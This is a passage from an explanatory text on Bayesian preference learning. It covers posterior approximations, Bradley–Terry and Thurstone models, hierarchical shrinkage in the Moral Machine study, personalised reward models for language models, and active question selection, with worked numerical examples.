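where μ is an option's estimated utility and the Σ terms are the remaining variances and covariance. Greater uncertainty about the utilities pulls the prediction towards 50%. Leaving out 2σ² gives the probability that the person *ranks* r above s.

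### Approximating the posterior

Normal priors and comparison answers do not combine into a normal posterior, so this prediction formula relies on an approximation. Three methods are common:

- The Laplace approximation finds the most probable set of utilities and fits a normal distribution around it. The width of this distribution comes from how sharply the posterior curves at its peak. Chu and Ghahramani use this method and prove that finding the peak is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck at a lower peak.
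- Expectation propagation replaces the likelihood of each answer with a normal curve, so that the product of all the terms is normal. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes it as more accurate than Laplace but slower.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws from the posterior itself, using the same kind of random walk as for orderings but through sets of utilities.

*Bayesian Modeling with Gaussian Processes using the GPstuff Toolbox* (2012) ranks Monte Carlo as the most accurate method for classification, a closely related problem, followed by expectation propagation and then Laplace. The order is reversed for speed.

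The Laplace approximation can be inaccurate when the person has given few answers. Suppose the weight on a single feature has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and the person picks the option that is one unit higher on that feature under the Bradley–Terry model. The exact posterior has a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 3.3, and the probability that the weight is positive is 0.89. The Laplace approximation has a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 2.8, and gives a probability of 0.79. The exact posterior falls steeply on the left and has a long tail on the right, which a symmetric curve around the peak cannot reproduce.

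*Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) found the same kind of error in an example with seven comparisons. At one of the points it examined, the Laplace approximation heavily underestimated both the mean and the range of the exact posterior. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still uses the approximation, and so does *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which learns users' preferences among language models to match each user with one.

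The learner can also use draws of utilities to get a probability for every ordering. It sorts the options by utility within each draw and counts how often each ordering appears. If A, B and C come out in that order in 3,900 of 10,000 draws, the probability of ABC is 0.39.

The next table does this for the three kidney patients after "A over B" and "B over C". The utilities have independent normal priors with standard deviation 1, and the noise is also independent and normal with standard deviation 1. With these settings, a person contradicts their own ordering on a quarter of questions on average, so the table includes the constant-error model with a 25% error rate for comparison.

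| Ordering | Constant error rate of 25% | Thurstone model |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| ACB | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| BAC | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| BCA | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| CAB | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| CBA | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The constant-error model gives ACB and BCA the same probability because each contradicts one answer. The Thurstone model makes ACB more than twice as probable as BCA, because the answer ACB contradicts is about two items that are next to each other in that ordering. It also gives A a 0.77 probability of ranking above C, compared with 0.68 under the constant-error model.

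### Utility and noise cannot be separated

The Thurstone formula depends only on the ratio of the utility gap to σ. Doubling every utility and the noise leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can distinguish strong preferences with careless answers from weak preferences with careful answers. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention, usually by setting the noise to a standard size. Adding a constant to every utility also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

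This does no harm when ranking options for one person, but it matters when a system adds up utilities from several people, because each person's utilities are in units of that person's own noise. Someone who answers carefully will appear to care more than someone who answers carelessly, and will have more influence on the total. Using a group of people as a prior for one person raises a similar problem.

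The relative sizes of one person's utility gaps also depend on the assumption that the noise is the same for every question. If a person finds two long patient descriptions confusing and answers almost at random, the learner will assign the two patients nearly equal utilities. Benavoli and Azzimonti show that the scale becomes partly identifiable if people can also answer that they notice no difference, because the smallest noticeable difference then serves as a unit.

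### What a wrong response model recovers

Suppose a person's true ordering is ABC and their answers follow the constant-error model with a 10% error rate. No Bradley–Terry scores can match this person's probabilities on all three pairs, because odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and for B over C would imply odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, but the true odds are 9 to 1. With equal numbers of questions about each pair, the fitted scores give the right order but probabilities of 84% for the neighbouring pairs and 96% for A over C, when all three should be 90%.

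Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the true choice probabilities. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores fits the true probabilities exactly, unlimited data will recover those probabilities. Otherwise the result depends partly on which pairs the researcher asked about.

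The choice of questions can change even the inferred ordering. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each, as a person who switches between several orderings might. If the researcher asks about each pair equally often, the fitted scores are all equal. If the researcher asks about the first two pairs ten times as often as the third, the model ranks A first and C last, and predicts that the person picks A over C 65% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Asking about the third pair ten times as often as each of the others reverses the ranking. A Bayesian learner with the same response model has the same problem, and its posterior will narrow around these misleading scores as answers accumulate.

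Pukdee and colleagues tested the result on simulated data. When the data fitted the Bradley–Terry model, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. When they altered the choice probabilities so that no set of scores could fit them, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points. The fitted scores converged on the same target in both cases, so stable scores are not evidence that the model is right.

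They also prove a bound on how accurately the fitted scores order pairs when the model is correct. The bound improves when the gaps between utilities are larger, because this leaves more room for estimation error. It also improves with better connectivity, meaning that the comparisons together constrain all the utilities the learner will need. For example, if each option has its own score, comparing A with B and C with D doesn't show whether the person prefers A to C. In a test with real preference data, models trained on safety-focused comparisons ordered general-purpose language-model responses correctly about 74% of the time, while models trained on comparisons from the same source as the test reached 82%. Another AI model had supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model.

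### When choosing an option lowers its score

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows that a linear utility can lower an option's score after a person picks it over another, though the person would probably expect the score to rise. Suppose patient a has one drink a day, patient b has two, and patient c has none but differs on another feature. The weights on drinking and on the other feature each have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so all three patients start with a score of 0. When the person picks a over b, the most probable weight on drinking falls to −0.40. Patient a's score falls to −0.40 and b's to −0.80, while c stays at 0 and now ranks first.

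The gap between a and b has moved in the right direction. a's drop relative to c is a reasonable inference if the person chose a because of drinking, but a mistake if they chose a for a reason the features leave out. Fageot and colleagues also worry about incentives. Someone who wants a to receive the kidney would do better not to answer this question, and people who notice such effects may start answering tactically.

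If the person first chooses a over b, a's expected utility changes in proportion to the variance of a's utility minus its covariance with b's utility. In the linear example, the variance is 1 and the covariance is 2, so a's expected utility falls. In the Gaussian process example, every option has variance 1 and the covariance between any two different options is below 1, so the first answer always raises the chosen option's expected utility. Later answers aren't guaranteed to do so, because each answer changes the covariances.

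Bradley–Terry models with an independent score for each option are monotone, meaning that an answer in favour of an option never lowers its score. But they leave the score of any option the person has not compared at zero. Fageot and colleagues prove that a model can generalize and still be monotone if its features meet a certain condition. The condition holds when options are sorted into categories and each option's score is the sum of a category score and a score of its own. For example, if the categories are video channels, choosing a video raises the estimated scores of other videos from the same channel.

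In simulations with random features, few models were monotone when options greatly outnumbered features, but adding a separate score for each option made considerably more of them monotone. Models that used both features and separate scores were also the most accurate in a simulation with 25 options and 500 comparisons, though the researchers had generated those data from a model of the same form.

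### Response times as extra evidence

People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so the time they take could help to show how strong a preference is. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, combine the Bradley–Terry model with a model of response times. In their most successful version, times follow an exponential distribution whose mean shrinks as the utility gap grows:

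$$\text{mean time} = \exp\left(-c_1\,|u(A)-u(B)| - c_2\right)$$

The learner estimates c₁ and c₂ along with the utilities. Suppose the mean time is 10 seconds for a large gap and 30 seconds for a near tie. An answer after 5 seconds then roughly doubles the odds that the gap is large, and an answer after 40 seconds divides them by about five. Similarly, the model treats a longer look at a feature as evidence that the options differ little in value on it.

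Jiang and colleagues tested the model on 30 students at Xi'an Jiaotong University, who each made 30 choices between real mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The contracts differed on six features, including monthly fee and data allowance. The researchers held out a fifth of each student's answers for testing and repeated this with 20 random splits. The best version used both response time and attention and predicted about 82% of the held-out answers correctly, which the researchers report as an 11.2% improvement over a model that used only the choices. The average improvement across all nine versions was 5.8%, and one version that used response times but not attention did slightly worse on average than the choices-only model.

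The result is promising, but several of the model's assumptions make it hard to interpret. Utilities run from 0 to 1 and go into the standard logistic formula, so the model never gives a choice a probability above 73%, however strong the preference. Each choice is therefore weak evidence, and some of the gain from timing data may disappear with a better noise setting. The model also assumes that response time and attention are independent once the utilities are known, although response time includes time spent looking at features. Finally, the model treats a long look as a sign of a small difference, but participants looked longest at the monthly fee, which was among the features that mattered most to them.

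The experiment included no moral choices, where the link between speed and strength of preference may be weaker. In Flanigan and Si's example, someone choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers may take a long time because they are torn, and the model would record a near tie. Someone who doesn't care whether they get the old sandwich or the plastic bag may answer in a second, which would count in the model as evidence of a clear preference.

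## Using other people's answers to learn about one person

The Moral Machine has about fourteen answers per respondent, on scenarios that can differ in more than a dozen features. That is too few to estimate a separate weight for each feature. A hierarchical model partly makes up for this by treating each person's weights as a draw from a group distribution, which it estimates from everyone's answers at once. The group distribution serves as the prior for each member's weights.

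### Shrinkage

Take a single weight, such as how much a person favours younger patients. Let m be the group's mean weight and τ² the variance between people. Let x be the estimate from this person's answers alone and s² its sampling variance, which measures how much x would vary if the person answered a fresh set of similar questions. If both distributions are normal, the posterior mean is

$$\frac{\tau^2 x + s^2 m}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

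Suppose the group mean is 0, the variance between people is 1, and the estimate from the person's own answers is 2, with a sampling variance of 3. The posterior mean is then (1 × 2 + 3 × 0)/4 = 0.5. Statisticians call this pull towards the group mean shrinkage. Sampling variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so three times as many answers would cut it to about 1. If the estimate stayed at 2, the posterior mean would then rise to about 1.0.

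On average, shrinkage is more accurate than using the person's own estimate alone or guessing the group mean for everyone. In the first case, the average squared error is 0.75 with shrinkage, 3 with the person's own estimate, and 1 with the group mean.

The amount of shrinkage depends on how much people differ. With the same estimate of 2 and sampling variance of 3, the posterior mean is 0.15 if the between-person variance is 0.25, and 1.14 if it is 4. A hierarchical model estimates this variance from the data, so it relies heavily on other people's answers only when the answers suggest that people have similar values.

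The formula is only approximate for choices between two options. In the earlier example, the person chose the patient who was one unit ahead nine times out of ten, and the weight estimated from those answers alone was 2.2, with a sampling variance of about 1.1. If the group's weights have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the formula gives 1.04, while the most probable weight under the logistic response model is 1.24.

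### The 2018 Moral Machine study

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied a hierarchical model to the Moral Machine. It built on *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017), which proposed that people learn moral principles by observing others. In that theory, a principle is a weight on an abstract concept, such as kinship, and people choose the outcome with the highest weighted total.

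In each Moral Machine scenario, people choose whether a car with failed brakes should swerve or stay on course. Kim and colleagues described each outcome by 24 counts, covering twenty kinds of character as well as circumstances such as crossing on a red light. They then used a table of zeros and ones to convert these counts into 18 abstract features. For example, two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing on red become 3 for "old", 1 for "female" and 3 for "red light". A female doctor counts towards both "female" and "doctor", so a person's choice about her is also evidence of how they value other women and other doctors.

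Utility is linear in these features, and the choice between swerving and staying follows the logistic Bradley–Terry rule. Because the features are counts, saving four children adds twice as much utility as saving two. The model therefore cannot represent someone who cares whether any child dies but not how many.

Each person's 18 weights come from a multivariate normal distribution with the group's mean weights and a covariance matrix, which describes how much people differ on each feature and how the weights vary together. Kim and colleagues give the example that a culture that highly values infants should also highly value pregnancy. If those two weights each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, learning that someone's weight on infants is one unit above the group mean raises their expected weight on pregnancy by 0.8, before they have answered any question about pregnancy.

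The covariance matrix needs a prior too. Kim and colleagues, who had 1,287 answers from 99 Danish respondents, used the LKJ distribution, a standard prior for correlations, with its parameter η set to 2. With 18 features, this gives each correlation a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the learner needs considerable evidence before it treats two weights as strongly correlated. They gave the group mean a normal prior centred on zero with the same covariance matrix, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary respondent who gives every feature zero weight. This respondent has little influence among 99 Danes but would make up a fifth of a group with only four real members. The fitted model showed clear differences between individual Danes as well as a shared group norm.

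### What the benchmarks measure

To test the model, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 respondents who had completed at least one session, and kept each person's first 13 scenarios. They drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 respondents and treated each sample as one group. They trained the model on each person's first eight answers and tested it on the other five. Eight answers alone cannot determine a person's 18 weights, so the results depended heavily on what the model could learn from the others in the group.

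They compared the model with three benchmarks:

| Model | What the weights apply to | Whose weights | Learns from other people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 24 characters and circumstances | One set for everyone | Yes, by pooling all answers |
| Benchmark 2 | 18 abstract features | One set for everyone | Yes, by pooling all answers |
| Benchmark 3 | 18 abstract features | A separate set for each person | No |
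| Hierarchical model | 18 abstract features | A separate set for each person | Yes, through the group distribution |

Benchmark 1 removes the abstract features, the individual weights and the group distribution from the full model. Benchmark 2 restores only the abstract features, so the gap between benchmarks 1 and 2 measures the gain from abstraction. The gap between benchmark 2 and the full model measures the gain from letting people differ. Benchmark 3 lets people differ but removes the group distribution, so its gap from the full model measures the gain from using other people's answers to learn about one person.

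The hierarchical model and the first two benchmarks became more accurate as the sample grew. As expected, Benchmark 3 did not improve, because other respondents' answers don't affect its estimates for any one person.

The last two gaps each combine several effects. The full model also estimates correlations between weights, which all three benchmarks leave out. Its advantage over benchmark 3 could come from using the average person's values, the amount people differ, or these correlations. A version with a group mean but no correlations would have helped separate these effects. The test also averages over respondents, so it does not show whether borrowing helps people with unusual values.

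Kim and colleagues then checked the model against response times, which they had not used to fit it. They took 22,451 judgments from 1,727 US respondents and excluded answers that took more than 120 seconds. For each judgment they calculated the model's certainty, meaning how far the predicted probability of swerving was from 0.5. People answered faster, on average, when certainty was higher. This suggests that the link between speed and strength of preference, which Jiang and colleagues later used for phone contracts, also holds for moral choices. However, scenarios with more characters may also take longer to read and could be harder to predict for other reasons. In a master's thesis the same year, Kim (2018) proposed using response time to help learn someone's values quickly, alongside abstraction and the relation between individuals and their society.

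### Pooling the users of language models

Developers of language models have a similar shortage of data. They commonly train a model using a reward model, which scores each candidate response. The usual reward model is a Bradley–Terry model fitted to many people's comparisons, and it gives a response the same score for every user. A personalised reward model lets the score depend on the user, but most users provide little feedback. In PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, participants had fewer than six conversations each on average.

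Recent methods usually share most of the model across people and fit only a small part to each person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) combines many shared parameters with a few personal ones, so a new user has to make only a few comparisons. *LoRe* (2025) learns several basic reward functions from existing users and estimates only the relative weights of these functions for a new user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses meta-learning, which often treats each user as a separate task and trains the shared model to adapt quickly to new users.

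These methods use other people's answers, but a model can do that without giving a posterior for each user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the Bayesian method. Its model converts each of a user's comparisons into a normal distribution over possible preferences, then multiplies these distributions together. The mean of the resulting distribution is an average that gives more weight to the more informative comparisons, calculated as in the shrinkage formula. The model then compares this distribution with a set of shared preference styles to estimate how much weight the user gives to each.

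On simulated users with very diverse preferences, this method predicted 95.3% of held-out choices, compared with 90.4% for a single reward model. On PRISM, where the users are real, it predicted 61.8%, compared with 60.1% for the single model. Its predicted probabilities on PRISM were also much closer to the actual frequencies, with an average calibration error of 2.7 percentage points instead of 8.4.

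Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested more directly whether the personal part helps. They split each user's weights into a population term and a personal deviation, and penalised large deviations. The penalty acts as a normal prior around the group mean, but the method gives no posterior. After fitting the model, they could set every personal deviation to zero and measure how much accuracy fell.

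Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point for a sample of 200 users from the Community Alignment dataset, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. The result was the same without the penalty and when only users with at least 200 comparisons were included. Personal terms didn't help on PRISM either. For 60 new users, fitting a personal deviation to 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons was never more accurate than using the population term alone, and with five comparisons it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

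The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. In one test on a dataset of simulated users who often disagreed, a user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared set. When the researchers added artificial preferences to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Real differences between users may be weaker than these, or the model's representation of the responses may not capture them.

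The small gain that Lee and colleagues found on PRISM is consistent with this result. They compared their method with a separately trained model that differed in several ways, so the gain may not come from learning about individuals. They also retrained the underlying language model, while Eldagla and colleagues left theirs fixed.

Published gains in this field need careful checking. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code for *LoRe* formatted rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, but left chosen responses as ordinary text, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. When they corrected the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the accuracy of the reward model *LoRe* was meant to improve on.

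### Modelling individual moral annotators

Individual differences are easier to detect when each person provides thousands of judgments. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral content. For each of five "moral foundations" (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), an annotator could mark a tweet as expressing the virtue, the corresponding vice or neither. Most tweets had three or four annotators, and annotators provided an average of about 5,600 sets of labels each.

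Ren and colleagues used one language model, BERT, for all the annotators to turn each tweet into a list of numbers, and compared two ways of adding a personal layer. The simpler one gave each annotator one number for each of the three labels, which made that label more or less likely on every tweet. A penalty kept the average annotator's adjustments near zero. The larger version gave each annotator 771 numbers, so that the model could also represent differences in how people respond to a tweet's content.

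They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of actual labels the model finds. The average score over labels and foundations was 62.6 out of 100 without a personal layer, 66.8 with the simple layer and 72.8 with the larger one. The larger layer helped most on authority and purity, where annotators agreed less than on care or fairness. On purity, the score rose from 56.3 to 72.9.

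Some of this improvement reflects labelling habits. Ren and colleagues got about the same performance when they replaced the simple layer's learned numbers with ones calculated from how often each annotator used each label. Some annotators also had no tweets in common with others, so the larger layer may have learned differences between topics as well as between people. Labelling what a tweet expresses is also a different task from choosing between two outcomes.

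People may also use different scales, which causes the problem with comparing utilities described earlier. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of mental healthcare questions annotated by clinicians, handles this with a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model that gives each annotator an offset and a slope. The researchers restricted the slopes to between 0.5 and 2 to remove some noise while keeping most of the disagreement. With these adjustments, the answer that the question's creator preferred always ranked among the top three of five, while under the ordinary model it sometimes ranked last. They note that this isn't an ideal measure, since the clinicians might have good reasons to disagree with the creator.

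### People with unusual views

The main objection to borrowing is that it pulls the estimate of an unusual person's preferences towards the majority's. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) raises this objection to averaging people's preferences. If 60% of annotators prefer direct responses and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model trained on the average will favour directness and serve the 40% badly. Shrinkage is a milder form of averaging, but it can have a similar effect when a person has given few answers.

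Shrinkage makes estimates less accurate, on average, for people far from the group mean. In the first example above, with a sampling variance of 3, it reduces the expected error for anyone whose true weight is within about 2.2 standard deviations of the mean. For people further out, about 2.5% of a normal population, their own noisy estimate would be more accurate on average. Shrinkage is still more accurate overall because it helps the other 97.5%.

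Three common replies are that the person can give more answers, that the model can estimate how much people differ, and that it can allow for several groups. To see how well these work, suppose 95% of people favour younger patients, with weights averaging 2, and 5% favour older patients, with weights averaging −1. The standard deviation within each group is 0.5. One member of the minority has a true weight of −1, and the estimate from their answers alone happens to be exactly right. The table gives this person's posterior mean after roughly two, five and twenty answers to questions in which the patients differ only in age, by one unit.

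| Prior for this person | About 2 answers | About 5 answers | About 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group only (mean 2, variance 0.25) | 1.77 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| One normal distribution, with mean and variance learned from everyone | 1.32 | 0.70 | −0.23 |
| Two groups, in the correct proportions | 1.29 | −0.18 | −1.00 |

More answers help in every row, but twenty answers about age alone is more than a Moral Machine session provides for all features together. Learning the variance is of limited help. The 5% minority raises it only from 0.25 to 0.68, and after five answers the learner still predicts that this person favours younger patients. Modelling the population as two groups works much better. The estimated probability that this person belongs to the minority is 17% after two answers and 66% after five.

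This comparison favours the two-group prior because that prior already includes the minority and what its members value. In practice, the learner must infer the group from the answers of enough people who share the view. The estimate for someone whose view nobody else holds would still shrink towards the nearest group. With a sampling variance of 1, for instance, a person whose own answers give an estimate of −4 would get a posterior mean of −1.6.

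Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured the problem in personalised reward models. They used one dataset in which the minority was the 15% of users with the least common preferences, and another in which three minority types each made up 5% of users. In the first, a single shared reward model correctly predicted 57% of the minority's choices and 88% of the majority's. Two personalised methods predicted even fewer of the minority's choices (50% and 34%). In the second, the shared model predicted only 31% of the minority's choices, worse than a coin flip, which suggests that it often predicted the majority's answer for people who wanted the opposite.

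A third personalised method did much better, correctly predicting 70% of the minority's choices in both datasets. Zhao and colleagues improved on it by training a specialist model for each group, then training one combined model to reproduce each specialist's predictions for its own group. This raised minority accuracy to 75% in the first dataset and 74% in the second, while majority accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. In the first dataset, the minority specialist had reached 87% for the minority but only 74% for the majority. The combined model can be used without knowing a new user's group, but training it requires group labels.

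Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that learning several groups without labels improves accuracy. Their prior is a mixture of normal distributions, one for each preference style. When they replaced the mixture with a single normal distribution, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.7% on the simulated users and from 61.8% to 60.2% on PRISM. These figures are averages over all users, so we can't tell from them how much the mixture helped people with rare preferences.

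None of these replies works if the shared features leave out what the minority cares about. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves that this can happen in recommender systems that compress everyone's ratings into a few dimensions. If the majority's and minority's tastes have nothing in common and the system tolerates a certain amount of error, it can drop the minority's dimensions entirely. Every majority user then gets their favourite item, while minority users get popular items they dislike. Kim and colleagues' 18 features pose a similar risk, because the model has no weight for anything outside the list that a respondent decides by, however many answers they give.

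## Which questions to ask and which answers to allow

Ten options make 45 pairwise comparisons, and few people have the patience to answer them all. A learner can ask fewer questions by choosing each one based on the earlier answers, which is called active learning. It can also learn more from each question by letting people say that they can't decide.

### Information gain

To compare possible questions, the learner needs a measure of its uncertainty about the ordering. The usual one is entropy:

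$$H(R) = -\sum_R P(R)\log_2 P(R)$$

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Six equally likely orderings have an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, and a single certain ordering has an entropy of zero. The information gain of a question q is the amount by which the learner expects the answer to lower the entropy:

$$\text{gain}(q) = H(R) - \sum_a P(a)\,H(R \mid a)$$

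With the same three kidney patients, a uniform prior and an error rate of 0.1, the single answer "A over B" gives ABC, ACB and CAB a probability of 0.30 each and the other three orderings 0.033 each. The entropy is then 2.05 bits.

Suppose the learner repeats the question. A ranks above B with probability 0.9, so the chance of hearing "A over B" again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. That answer would lower the entropy to 1.68 bits. The opposite answer, with probability 0.18, would cancel the first one and return the entropy to 2.58 bits. The expected entropy is 0.82 × 1.68 + 0.18 × 2.58 = 1.84 bits, so the expected gain is 0.21 bits.

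Now suppose it asks about B and C. B ranks above C in ABC, BAC and BCA, which together have probability 0.367, so the chance of hearing "B over C" is 0.367 × 0.9 + 0.633 × 0.1 = 0.39. Either answer would lower the entropy to about 1.56 bits, a gain of 0.50 bits.

| Next question | Chance of each answer | Entropy after each answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, again | 82% A, 18% B | 1.68, 2.58 | 0.21 |
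| B or C | 39% B, 61% C | 1.56, 1.55 | 0.50 |
| A or C | 61% A, 39% C | 1.55, 1.56 | 0.50 |

A new question is therefore worth more than twice as much as a repeat, assuming the learner knows the error rate. If it doesn't, repeats are also useful as the most direct way to find out how often the person contradicts themselves.

The last two questions tie only because the goal is to learn the whole ordering. If a hospital has one kidney to give, only first place matters, and the question about A and C is much better. It yields 0.46 bits about who ranks first, compared with 0.18 for the question about B and C, because B is already unlikely to be the person's first choice.

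### Bayesian active learning by disagreement

Computing the entropy of every possible posterior is slow when there are many orderings, or when the unknown is a set of utilities. Houlsby and colleagues (2011) avoided this in a method called Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. It uses an equivalent formula that needs only the entropy of the answers:

$$\text{gain}(q) = H(a) - \sum_R P(R)\,H(a \mid R)$$

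The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the true ordering, averaged over the orderings it still considers possible. The terms are 0.68 and 0.47 bits for the repeated question, and 0.97 and 0.47 bits for each of the other two. The differences are 0.21 and 0.50 bits, as before.

With a constant error rate, the second term is the same for every question, so the best question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. In a Bradley–Terry model, an answer can be hard to predict and still reveal nothing about the person's utilities. Suppose the learner is split evenly between two sets of utilities. On one question, both sets predict a 50% chance of each answer. On another, the first set gives "A" a 90% chance and the second gives it a 10% chance. The learner's overall prediction is 50% for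 both questions, but the first question has a gain of zero and the second question has a gain of 0.53 bits. The second question's answer helps tell the two sets apart because their predictions differ, which is the disagreement in the method's name.

When there are many possible questions and utilities are continuous, the learner has to approximate the best question. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, discussed below, it picks 50 possible questions at random, estimates the gain from each using 50 samples from the posterior, and asks the one with the highest estimated gain.

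### When active questions beat random ones

The gain from an active question is an expectation under the learner's own model, so a wrong model can lead it to ask the wrong questions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, name three assumptions behind the method:

- the person's preferences are stable and do not depend on the sequence of questions;
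- the learner is using a class of models that can represent those preferences;
- the answers contain only limited noise.

They cite research in moral psychology to argue that moral judgments may violate all three. People facing unfamiliar dilemmas may form their preferences as they answer, and the weight they give one feature can depend on another feature.

To see how much this matters, the researchers simulated people who compared options with 3 to 15 features. Most had a linear utility with random weights. The learner asked up to 50 questions, and the researchers then tested its predictions on 1,000 new comparisons, averaging over 50 simulated people for each setting. They compared random questions with two active methods. One was BALD, and the other fitted a boundary between the two answers and asked about the pair nearest to it.

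In the first set of simulations, a person's weights changed once, after about 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some people started to rely on a single feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. Before the change, both active methods did better than random questions. With five features and an early change to the person's single most important feature, BALD fell behind but regained its lead within about ten questions. With ten features and a later change, both active methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their questions to refine an estimate that was now out of date.

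In the second set, the learner used the wrong class of models. It always fitted a linear utility, but some people decided by a short series of if-then rules, some let one feature change the weight of another, and some used features the learner could not observe. The active methods kept an advantage over random questions when the mismatch was small, such as a few interactions among many features. The advantage shrank as the mismatch grew, and for people who used if-then rules on a few features, the active methods did about as well as random questions or worse.

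The effect of noise depended on its source. In one version, the person had fixed weights but made random errors when comparing the two utilities, as in the Thurstone model. BALD beat random questions even with a lot of this noise. In the other version, the person's weights themselves varied from question to question around an average, and at almost every noise level neither active method had a clear advantage. It is hard to tell from an inconsistent answer which kind of noise produced it.

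Keswani and colleagues suggest some remedies, such as ignoring the first few answers, giving recent answers more weight, or allowing for interactions between features. Most of these require knowing in advance which assumption will fail. As a guide to Bayesian learning, the simulations also slightly favour the random baseline, because the BALD version used a posterior only to pick questions and then fitted a single set of weights by a non-Bayesian method. All the people were simulated, so the results show which violations would be harmful but not how common they are. When researchers repeated kidney questions, people's answers did change, so the first set of violations also occurs with real people.

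Active learning also makes a wrong response model harder to notice. Pukdee and colleagues showed that a Bradley–Terry model that can't match someone's choices may give a different ordering depending on which pairs the researcher asks about. An active learner uses that same wrong model to pick the pairs. The researcher could check the model's predictions against answers to some randomly chosen questions.

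### Choosing a goal for the questions

Even with the right model, choosing questions requires deciding which uncertainty to reduce. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) compares several such goals. It applies them to marking student essays, where teachers judge which of two essays is better and a model turns the judgments into a ranking.

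The simplest strategy is to ask about the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict. Jayasinghe and colleagues worry that this can waste questions on pairs that matter little for the overall ranking. They developed three alternatives that evaluate each candidate question by updating the model on each possible answer and averaging the results. The first picks the question expected to change the current ranking most, measured by Kendall distance. The second picks the question expected to leave the least uncertainty about each item's rank. The third picks the question expected to separate the items' scores most, relative to the uncertainty in those scores.

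Looking ahead like this takes a lot of computation. With 20 items there are 190 pairs, each with two possible answers, so an exact calculation would need 380 separate runs of Markov chain Monte Carlo before every question. The researchers use a quick normal approximation instead.

The researchers tested the strategies on artificial rankings of 5 to 25 items, with 5 to 30 comparisons per item. At low and moderate noise, the simple strategy recovered the ranking best, despite their worry about it. At the highest noise level, the strategy based on separating the scores produced better rankings. The simple strategy may have lost its advantage because heavy noise alone can make a pair hard to predict, by bringing any judgment of it close to a coin toss. With moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with random ones had little effect on the ranking.

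Choosing questions based on earlier answers doesn't invalidate Bayes' rule, because the probability that the response model gives an answer doesn't depend on why the learner asked the question. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that the posterior settles on the true scores if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and every pair keeps receiving at least a fixed share of the questions. A learner can guarantee that share by occasionally asking about a random pair.

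The same model provides a measure for deciding when to stop asking for comparisons, called "posterior separation reliability". It is 1 minus the ratio of the average posterior variance of the items' scores to the variance between their estimated scores. If three items have estimated scores of −1, 0 and 1, each with a posterior variance of 0.2, the reliability is 1 − 0.2/0.67 = 0.7. It approaches 1 as the uncertainty disappears. In the experiments, it rose along with accuracy as comparisons accumulated. However, it only measures how much uncertainty remains in the estimates, so they can still be wrong when reliability is high.

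### Answers that a forced choice leaves out

In the earlier examples, the person choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers is in conflict because they have strong reasons on both sides, while the person choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag is indifferent because they have no strong reason on either. If both have to choose and pick at random, a Bradley–Terry model infers only that each person's two options have nearly equal utility.

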